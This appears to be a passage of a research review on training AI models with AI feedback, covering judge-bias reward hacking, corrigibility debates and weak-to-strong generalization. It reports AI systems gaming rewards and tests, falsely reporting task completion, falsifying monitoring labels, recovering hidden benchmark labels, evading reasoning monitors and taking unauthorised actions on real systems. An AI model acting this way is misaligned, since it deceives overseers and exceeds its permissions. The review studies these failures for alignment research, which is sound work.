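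The type of data also affected how far the improvement spread. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The advice data gave the best overall result in the audit, despite resembling the tests least.

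Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier success, since Kutasov and colleagues had compared many datasets to find a few that generalised well. They also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training that encourages it.

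### Which earlier findings apply

Rubric-based reinforcement learning, in which a judge model scores answers against written criteria, is another common source of model feedback. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that developers have applied it to creative writing, health care and scientific assistance, among other tasks. They cite a 2025 method by Zhiling Ye and colleagues that combines rubrics with self-rewarding.

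These methods differ from one another, and from the self-rewarding models of Yuan and colleagues, in how closely the judge depends on the policy:

| Method | Source of feedback | Is the source updated? | Rounds | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, supervised stage | The helpful model revises its own answers | No | One | Principles, example critiques, human-written requests |
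| Constitutional AI, reinforcement learning | A feedback model, through a preference model | No | Many, with the same preference model | Principles, human labels for helpfulness |
| Advice data for Claude | Claude Sonnet 4 rewrites its own answers | No | One | Constitution, human choice of data and tests |
| Rubric experiments by Wang and colleagues | A larger model from the same developer | No | Many, with the same judge | Written rubrics |
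| Self-rewarding | The policy | Yes, every round | Two | Human rankings, another company's model for choosing when to stop |

Using a frozen preference model removes one cause of error amplification. Under majority voting, a wrong answer earns more reward as the policy gives it more often, which is an extreme case of policy-reward coupling. A frozen preference model gives an answer the same score no matter how often the policy produces it. Constitutional AI uses such a model, so findings that majority voting drives a policy toward always giving its most common answer don't carry over to it directly.

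A frozen judge can still make the same mistakes throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the judge repeatedly scores new answers, and training reinforces those that score well, including any that the judge wrongly scores highly. The drift towards a verifier's assumptions that Yi and colleagues studied is therefore more relevant here than the collapse of majority voting.

Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs, applies only in part to Constitutional AI. The same model writes both answers in a pair, so the judge can't favour one because of which model wrote it. It may still favour familiar wording, or overrate an answer that contains an error the judge would also make.

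The supervised stage has only one round of imitation, so an error has little opportunity to grow. Roe and colleagues found that traits mostly persisted or faded under repeated imitation but grew under continual DPO. Constitutional AI also starts its fine-tuning from a fresh pretrained model, much like the restarts that limited growth in their experiments. But if each Claude model generates training data for its successor, the releases form a slower chain of self-training. A blind spot could then pass from one model to the next unless somebody finds it or chooses a different model to generate the data.

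### Biases planted in a judge

To study how a policy exploits a judge's errors, Wang and colleagues planted errors they already knew about. They trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning and used the larger Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. The reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the judge's ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the answer shows a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise by the model for its own answer. The policy trained on the biased reward while the researchers tracked both parts.

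They counted hacking as having begun once the gap between the biased and clean rewards had grown and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The last column gives results on a separate benchmark for each task, on which the original model scored 31.7 for following instructions and 42.8 for health questions:

| Task | Planted bias | Training step when hacking began | Benchmark score |
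|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The policy learned to exploit the wording and self-praise biases on both tasks. It did not learn to exploit the bias toward blessings when following instructions, or the bias toward a fixed format when answering health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in the model's answers for the policy to learn to exploit them, and that it might have done so with longer training.

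Self-praise took longest to emerge but did the most damage, leaving the model worse on each task's benchmark than before training. The wording and blessing biases also left the model worse on the instruction benchmark. On health questions, the models trained with those two biases improved slightly, but less than the model trained on the clean reward.

The timing depended on how often a feature occurred in good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, the odds that the feature appears in a successful answer divided by the odds that it appears in an unsuccessful one. The ratio for wording was 1.09 on instructions and 0.91 on health questions, while for self-praise it was 0.53 and 0.57. Training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them, so a feature with a high ratio can spread before the policy has learned to exploit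 it. This evidence comes from only six runs, but the order was similar when the researchers changed the bonus size.

A feature also has to be easy to produce to spread quickly. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced words, blessings and self-praise 95% to 100% of the time, but the required format only 66% of the time. After hacking began, the format spread much more slowly than the other features.

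These results suggest that a judge's bias is easier to exploit if it favours something the policy already does. A model that judges its own answers may well have such biases, because the same training shaped its writing and its preferences. The experiment didn't test this directly, since the judge was a separate model with artificial biases. It also covered only one small policy, and the "clean" judge may have had unintended biases.

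Some ordinary tests would not have revealed the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to difficult requests, the instruction-following model trained to praise itself scored 10.5, while the one trained on the clean reward scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the self-praising model's habits led to higher scores from the benchmark's judge.

Monitors that read the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. An agent that compared answers from early and late in training detected it in all six.

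### Correcting one bias at a time

A developer who finds a bias can subtract it from the reward, but the policy may then exploit a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with length penalties in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong reward model and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. The penalties shortened the answers as intended, but they also made the policy overconfident and reduced its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Training against the reward model without a penalty caused neither problem.

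A penalty on length can also penalise caution, because caveats and explanations take up space. Suppose the reward model gives 3 points to a careful, correct answer of 200 tokens and 2 points to a confident, wrong answer of 50 tokens. If the policy initially gives both equal probability and $\beta=1$, the exact solution of the standard objective gives the correct answer a probability of 73%. Deducting one point per 100 tokens changes the rewards to 1 and 1.5, which lowers the correct answer's probability to 38%.

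Fein and colleagues had tested five reward models, including the one in the experiment, for a bias against expressions of doubt. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with uncertainty. Their accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer included an expression of doubt. A policy may therefore still earn more reward by sounding certain, even when longer answers no longer help.

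Fein and colleagues also found that some corrections had gone too far. They compared a wrong answer to a mathematics problem with two correct ones, one of ordinary length and one padded to almost three times as many words. An older reward model chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was padded. Several researchers worked on both papers, so the papers' findings are not fully independent.

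Lamparth and colleagues explain why developers may not notice the substitution. A common correction is

$$R'(x,y)=R(x,y)-g\,\phi(x,y)$$

where $\phi$ is a feature such as length and $g$ measures how strongly the reward depends on it in a fixed collection of answers. On that collection, the corrected reward no longer depends on length, because the researchers chose $g$ to make it so. But training changes what the policy writes, and in the new answers length may be related differently to confidence and correctness.

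Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed from a fixed collection of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if someone knows the true quality of every answer in the collection, because the result also depends on answers that the policy has yet to write. Of 30 published works on reducing such biases, none reported the evidence needed to distinguish these outcomes. They recommend testing a correction on answers from at least two policies optimised for the new reward, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

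### Judgements without an answer key

The trivia questions exposed the policy's overconfidence because they had known answers. Similarly, running code or verifying a proof with a proof checker can reveal a mistake that the policy and its judge share. Judgements about honesty and harm mostly lack such checks. Whether medical advice is harmful may depend on who receives it and what they do next, and an answer can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence in it is true.

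Adding more model judges doesn't necessarily catch more errors, because a judge, a preference model and an automated auditor may all miss the same ones. Without a separate source of correct judgements, a developer can't tell whether the models agree because they are right or because they share a mistake.

Some aspects of values do have useful tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents develop training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The agents proposed methods, used them to train a model for about 30 minutes at a time, and used public benchmarks to guide their next attempts. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The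 improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to simulated conversations and to larger models.

A model designed the training, but the benchmarks supplied outside information because people had already identified the alignment failures and worked out how to measure them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner contrast this with tasks where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's mistakes go undetected. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), describes success in alignment research as enormously challenging to measure.

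Benchmarks become less informative when developers train too closely on them. A developer who looked only at the blackmail tests might have judged Claude Sonnet 4.5 safe.

### Are principles and audits outside information?

Defenders of these methods can reply that the feedback never comes from the model alone. People write the principles, examine the results and change the training when something looks wrong. Constitutional AI supports this reply, because people noticed the model's repetitive reassurances and reduced them by changing a few sentences.

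The principles contain very little information about particular cases. If a principle asks for the answer that a wise and ethical person would give, the model has to use its own idea of wisdom and ethics to decide which answer that is. When Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles used for revisions, the harmlessness scores hardly changed. This may be partly because many of the principles were similar, but it also fits the view that the model already had a general notion of harm and the principles mainly prompted it to apply that notion. If the notion is wrong in some type of case, a general principle won't correct it.

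A longer constitution can settle more cases. In the experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, the final rewriting step, in which Claude saw the relevant section, cut misbehaviour from 19% to about 1%. But they tested the step's importance by removing it entirely, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the constitution's text from the benefit of giving Claude a second chance to improve its answer. The tests show more clearly that outside information helped, because people had decided in advance, without relying on Claude's judgement, that blackmail was unacceptable.

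Audits bring in more information about particular cases as long as people do them. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay on recent alignment work, reports that during 2025 Claude took over automated auditing and most of the reading of transcripts. An auditor from the same model family could share the blind spots of the model it examines. Anthropic has published case studies in which leading models from several developers falsified labels meant for monitoring AI systems, so a model used as a monitor may recognise bad behaviour and not report it.

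It is also becoming harder for people to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. That evidence wouldn't depend on what the model writes, although someone would still have to decide which behaviour was acceptable.

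Real incidents provide outside information that doesn't depend on a judge. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In a fourth case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The developers had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for these tests. Anthropic attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in earlier reports on its models, so its audits had detected them but had not prevented the incidents. Anthropic began an in-depth analysis and planned an independent review with METR, an organisation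 that evaluates AI models.

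## Can a partly aligned model correct its own errors over successive rounds?

When each model helps train the next, a flaw in an early version could shrink or grow over the generations. Suppose a model is honest in nearly every situation but slightly distorts the truth when the truth would upset the user. It may detect this habit and help its developers remove it from the next model. Or it may write training data that contains the habit, then approve the data because its standard for honesty has the same flaw. Alignment researchers were debating which outcome to expect long before models could do this work.

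### The basin of attraction

The optimistic case goes back to *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017), a blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A corrigible AI helps the people in charge of it find out whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes and stay in control. Christiano claims that a sufficiently corrigible AI will tend to become more corrigible, so a "broad basin of attraction" surrounds acceptable outcomes. On this view, an AI that starts anywhere in the basin will tend to move toward an acceptable outcome.

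The argument for self-correction depends on which successors an AI prefers to build. An agent generally prefers successors that share its own preferences. If those are a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences, its successors will inherit the distortion and may add to it. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It doesn't need to know exactly what those are, because even a rough understanding of them includes the fact that the overseer wants to be understood better, so developers only need to get a model close enough for correction to begin.

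Christiano doesn't expect every kind of deference to work this way. If an AI accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term goals and deferring serves them, a slight difference in goals would make the two adversaries. Christiano is more hopeful about "act-based" agents, which follow the overseer's short-term preferences. Such an agent shuts down when someone presses the off button because the overseer wants it to at that moment. An agent can predict that people want the button to work, or that they dislike lies, without a detailed theory of human values, and Christiano expects smarter agents to predict this more reliably.

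Christiano also calls the argument informal and simplified. Some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin, and an AI that learned corrigibility from examples could still fail in unfamiliar situations. The training scheme he had in mind has since lost some supporters. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026), Steven Byrnes separates the idea of an approval-seeking agent from the method for building one, and he doubts the method.

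### Correcting errors faster than training copies them

A simple calculation, invented here as an illustration, shows what the two sides disagree about. Let $e_t$ be the share of situations in which generation $t$ behaves wrongly:

$$e_{t+1}=e_t\,(1-c+a)+b$$

Here $c$ is the share of existing errors that the developers and the model correct, $a$ is the share that training copies onto further situations, and $b$ is the rate of entirely new errors.

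Suppose the error starts at 10% and $b$ is 1%. With $c=0.3$ and $a=0.1$, it falls to 9% in the next generation and eventually levels off at 5%. With $c=0.1$ and $a=0.3$, it rises to 13%, 17% and 21% over the next three generations. An agent that passes on its own preferences has $c=0$, so its errors never shrink. Christiano's claim amounts to $c$ exceeding $a$ for any roughly corrigible model. Nobody has measured either number over real generations of models, and both would probably change as models became more capable.

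A single value of $c$ also hides differences between kinds of error. If the policy and its judge share a mistake, the judge approves of it and nothing prompts a correction, so $c$ is close to zero for that mistake. Suppose that 8 of the 10 percentage points are errors the judge can recognise, with $c=0.6$, and the other 2 are shared errors, with $c=0$. If $a$ is 0.1 for both kinds and no new errors arise, the error rates are:

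| Generation | Recognisable errors | Shared errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

The total falls by two-thirds over four generations while the shared flaw grows by almost half. A developer who measured progress with the same judge would see only the first column and conclude that the errors had nearly vanished. Self-distillation can similarly remove scattered errors but leave a systematic one in place.

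### Faults that self-agreement removes and faults that it strengthens

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested which faults survive when a model trains on its own outputs. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers across repeated samples, different wordings or different formats. The researchers fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four faults, producing 108 flawed models. They then applied seven methods, including versions of self-refinement and self-rewarding.

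Reward hacking generally decreased, as did emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. Sycophancy usually increased, with only 12% to 42% of runs reducing it, depending on the method. The sycophantic models had trained on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right, and had learned to confirm wrong answers too.

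Africa and Mani's explanation is that agreement removes a fault that appears only under some wordings, because most of the answers don't show it, while a fault that appears under every wording becomes part of the consensus. They also proved that training on the highest-scoring of several generated answers strengthens a fault if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and weakens the fault if they are less likely to. Suppose 30% of a model's answers flatter the user, and the method picks the highest-scoring of three. Then 66% of the chosen answers will be flattering if flattering answers always score higher, and 3% if they always score lower.

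In most of the experiments, however, scores and faults were too weakly related for selection to explain the changes. Fine-tuning a model on its own outputs without selection accounted for much of the decrease in the brittle faults. This agrees with Roe and colleagues' finding that implanted traits mostly persisted or faded under imitation. Selection and self-refinement contributed to the growth in sycophancy. The experiments covered only one round and used implanted faults, so they don't show how naturally arising faults would change over many rounds.

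### A model may see an error and not correct it

The number $c$ reflects both whether a model can recognise an error and whether it acts on what it recognises. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites relevant results from developers' own tests. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. A more capable model would be better at spotting such behaviour in its successor, but also better at hiding it.

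The overseer may be wrong too. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (Dai, 2022), Wei Dai points out that the overseer and the corrigible AI together form a system with its own distorted values. People may hold mistaken moral beliefs, avoid arguments against them, or choose advisers who agree with them, and a perfectly corrigible AI would help carry those mistakes forward. Dai argues that calling the result safe requires assuming that human values also have a basin of attraction. But if they do, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could also start from a rough copy and correct its errors, so corrigibility loses much of its advantage.

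One commenter replied that such a basin may exist for people and AIs that start with reasonably good principles and are careful enough to keep looking for flaws in their own reasoning. They could then remove mistakes faster than they introduce them, which is the condition that $c$ exceeds $a$, applied to moral thinking. Dai doubted that humanity would be that careful, and estimated that the equivalent of three people worked full-time on the relevant questions.

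In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong questions whether corrigibility is a simpler target than human values. He argues that, outside a few easy cases, an AI has to work out human values to know what counts as manipulating its overseer or keeping them in control, and that this becomes more true as its decisions become more powerful and longer-term.

Jeremy Gillen makes a different objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He accepts that developers and a cooperative AI will fix the problems they can see, but expects the process to "run out of fuel" before it reaches the most important ones. He compares the task to building a cargo ship that has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builder can test it only on a lake. The builder can find and fix leaks and drag through these tests, but needs a theory of how the ocean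 differs from the lake to predict how rusted bolts will hold up in high waves.

For an AI, the lake is a test in which it has little control and has had little time to reflect. The storm comes after it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it behaves as it does. By analogy with people, Gillen suggests several flaws that could stay invisible until then:

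- A model may defer to people out of habit, then examine the habit and drop it.
- It may act to satisfy an imagined overseer, and stop once it knows more than that overseer would.
- It may have a desire that it never considers until it has the means to fulfil it.

The usual way of fixing a model could make such flaws harder to find. Developers train the model against examples of the bad behaviour, and the behaviour disappears from the tests whether or not its cause has gone. In Anthropic's work on blackmail, only a broader audit that differed from the training data revealed that the problem remained.

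Readers of Gillen's post questioned whether an AI's motives would change suddenly. A slow change would give developers time to act. One reader asked why an AI could not notice a change as it began and report it while still willing to. Gillen agreed that this could happen but expected most such changes to be fast, because a mind that turns its attention to a mistaken belief can usually correct it at once. Another reader answered that people often take years to break habits they no longer endorse, and tend to leave a religion in stages.

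Gillen was also asked why he assumed that the AI had no genuine wish to be corrigible. He answered that models with many different motives would pass the same tests, so training doesn't determine which motives a model ends up with. He is nearly certain that the intended property would not survive. He bases this estimate on imagined designs that pass every test and fail later, and he admits that this method can overstate the danger by counting far-fetched flaws. Neither side has measurements to settle the question, and both rely heavily on comparisons with human psychology.

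### Learning from a weaker teacher's faulty labels

One part of the question is easier to test, namely whether a model inherits the mistakes of the model that taught it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI designed an experiment to imitate people supervising a system more capable than they are. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger pretrained model on those labels. This reproduces one link in a chain where each model trains the next, although it is not self-training because the teacher and student are separate models.

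They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{strong model's accuracy with true labels}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75%, and the strong model's would be 90% when trained on true labels, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero.

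The students consistently outperformed their teachers. On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. A strong pretrained model may already represent the right distinction, so the labels only need to be good enough to identify it. Adding a loss term that encouraged the student to make confident predictions, even against the teacher's label, raised the figure to nearly 80%. This term helps when the student is right and the teacher is wrong, but it would also reinforce the student's own initial mistakes, as in ordinary confirmation bias.

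Recovery was poor on the task closest to alignment, predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues also warn that the experiment may overstate how well the method works. Future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, which may make human errors easier for them to copy than a tiny model's errors were for GPT-4. GPT-4's pretraining data also included a great deal of human-level work, whereas no text shows superhuman work.

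Later theory connects the student's gain to its disagreement with the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives an earlier result of this kind:

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}}\le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}}-(\text{Misfit}-\epsilon)$$

The misfit is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder that is small only under favourable conditions. If the teacher's error is 0.20, the misfit 0.08 and the remainder 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.14. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has no misfit, so the formula guarantees no gain. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because a student can also depart from correct labels, in which case the remainder cancels the benefit.

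According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student model inherits the components of its teacher's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. The most accurate teacher is therefore not always the best one, since its few errors may be ones the student inherits. Inherited error is a worry for successive models from one developer because their designs and training data are similar, so each model can probably represent most of its predecessor's mistakes.

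*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that a poor or badly calibrated teacher limits the student, and that training for too long makes the student overfit the faulty labels. Early stopping is one of three standard explanations for why students beat their teachers, along with greater capacity and stronger regularisation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) removes all three advantages and examines the effect of how many examples the teacher labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers and data with systematic biases, such as those tied to demographic groups. Its remedy is to retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, which again depends on that confidence being justified.

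### Choosing which labels to trust

The best recent results come from discarding unreliable labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict whether each of the teacher's answers was correct. The network read the teacher's internal activity at the end of the answer instead of its stated confidence. It learned from a general-knowledge test with known answers, and the researchers then applied it to five other sets of multiple-choice questions. In one comparison, the teacher was a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that answered 43.1% of questions correctly. Its student had 13 billion parameters:

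| Training data for the student | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Teacher's answers, chosen at random | 74.7% |
| Answers about which the teacher was most confident | 75.1% |
| Answers on which two weak teachers agreed | 76.7% |
| Answers that a separate reward model preferred | 78.4% |
| Answers that the trust function preferred | 80.9% |
| True answers | 81.2% |

The teacher's internal activity was a much better guide to which of its answers were right than its own confidence, which was barely better than chance. In five of eight pairs of models, students trained on the trusted answers did as well as those trained on true answers. They did better in one pair and worse in two.

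In mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter student improved from 18.9% to 26.6% after training on filtered answers from a teacher that solved only 4.3% of the problems in the final test. Training on true answers gave 27.4%. Randomly chosen answers from the same teacher gave 26.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the filter.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also built a chain in which each student became the next teacher, and the gains accumulated. A trust function is based on the activity of one particular teacher, so each new teacher needs a new trust function. Training each one requires true answers, so the chain receives outside information at every step. The trust functions worked on new questions of the same type but did worse when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A trust function trained on factual questions may therefore be little help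 in assessing whether a judgement of harm is sound.

### Can the policy and the judge improve together?

Without known correct answers, the policy and the judge have to learn from each other. A better judge selects better training examples for the policy, and a better policy gives the judge a more reliable reference for what a right answer looks like. The first self-rewarding models improved slightly at both answering and judging, but longer runs with other models often reversed the gains.

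Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe a method that makes this mutual dependence explicit. The task is to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, with labels from a weak teacher. The method has four steps:

1. The strong model states how likely each answer is to be the better one, before any training.
2. A statistical model estimates how often the weak teacher is right on examples of this kind.
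3. Bayes' rule combines the two into a new soft label.
4. The strong model trains on the new labels, and its improved predictions feed into another round of estimates.

The method ran the last step twice and recovered 0.78 of the performance gap.

Suppose the teacher prefers answer A and is right on 70% of such pairs, while the strong model gives A a probability of 20%. The odds for A are $(0.2/0.8)\times(0.7/0.3)=0.58$, so the new label gives A a probability of 37% and favours B. If training on that label lowers the strong model's probability for A to 10%, the next label gives A only 21%. The new labels correct the teacher if B is better, but if A is better they overturn a correct label, and the second round reinforces the mistake.

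The teacher's labels alone can't show which has happened. Suppose A and B are each the better answer half the time, and the teacher is right on 80% of pairs. The teacher's labels would be the same if every true label were reversed and the teacher were wrong on 80% of pairs. Only the strong model's initial preferences favour one explanation over the other, so they determine which one the procedure moves towards. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the base model's weak initial preferences.

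The policy and the judge can therefore improve together, but only if the starting model is right more often than wrong on each kind of case and the judge's mistakes differ from the policy's. In self-rewarding training, the same network is both policy and judge, so an update that gives the policy a bad habit can also make the judge score that habit more highly.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

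Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents devised that method while working in parallel on weak-to-strong training. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results with one another. After five days and about $18,000, their best method recovered 0.97 of the performance gap on the preference data, with Qwen models as teacher and student. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23.

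The agents' students trained without true labels, but the agents had outside information because they could submit predictions, as often as they liked, to a program that scored them against those labels. They used the scores to decide which ideas to keep, and they also exploited them. Some recovered the hidden labels by changing single predictions and watching the score. Others trained many models with different random seeds, picked the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. The agents' best method still worked on two new datasets, one in mathematics and one in programming, while a second method worked only in mathematics.

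The experiment is strong evidence that AI systems can search for training methods when somebody can score the result. In a later project, Chen, Wen and Kirchner came closer to the case that Christiano had in mind. Besides fixing ten known failures in small open models, they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment-related training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and the researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the ten failures significantly worse.

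After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best dataset had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 selected its data using the same audit, which probably favours its result. The successor was also barely stronger than its trainer, scoring 158 against 156 on an index that combines many capability tests.

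In the experiments on open models, 74% of the methods the agents proposed used the target model's own outputs, and the rules forbade copying from stronger models. So a model's outputs can help repair its faults when an external benchmark is used to choose which repairs to keep. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark yet, so an automated researcher has nothing to optimise.

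Bowkis and colleagues examine what happens as AI systems take over judgements that can't be made with benchmarks. They criticise a plan in which each generation of agents gathers evidence that the next one is safe, and people rely on the combined assessment to decide whether to deploy it. Bowkis and colleagues assume that no agent is deliberately sabotaging the work, but still expect undetected errors, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. If agents also design the measurements, a flaw in a measurement carries over to every method optimised against it.

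Combining evidence from several papers is also difficult because the papers may share assumptions. Suppose ten research papers each double the odds that the next model is safe, starting from even odds. The odds rise to 1,024 to 1 if the papers are independent, but only to 2 to 1 if all ten depend on one assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence. Agents with the same parameters and training data are especially likely to share assumptions, and a reader may not be able to tell from the papers whether they do.

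Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment, unlike most sciences, can't count on later experiments to expose an overconfident assessment, because the first clear sign of the mistake may be a dangerous model already in use. They recommend testing AI models that do research on problems whose answers someone already knows, such as finished projects that the models have not read about, or questions that experts can settle and other people can't. Those tests would give a direct estimate of how often these models catch errors in work that their supervisors find hard to check.
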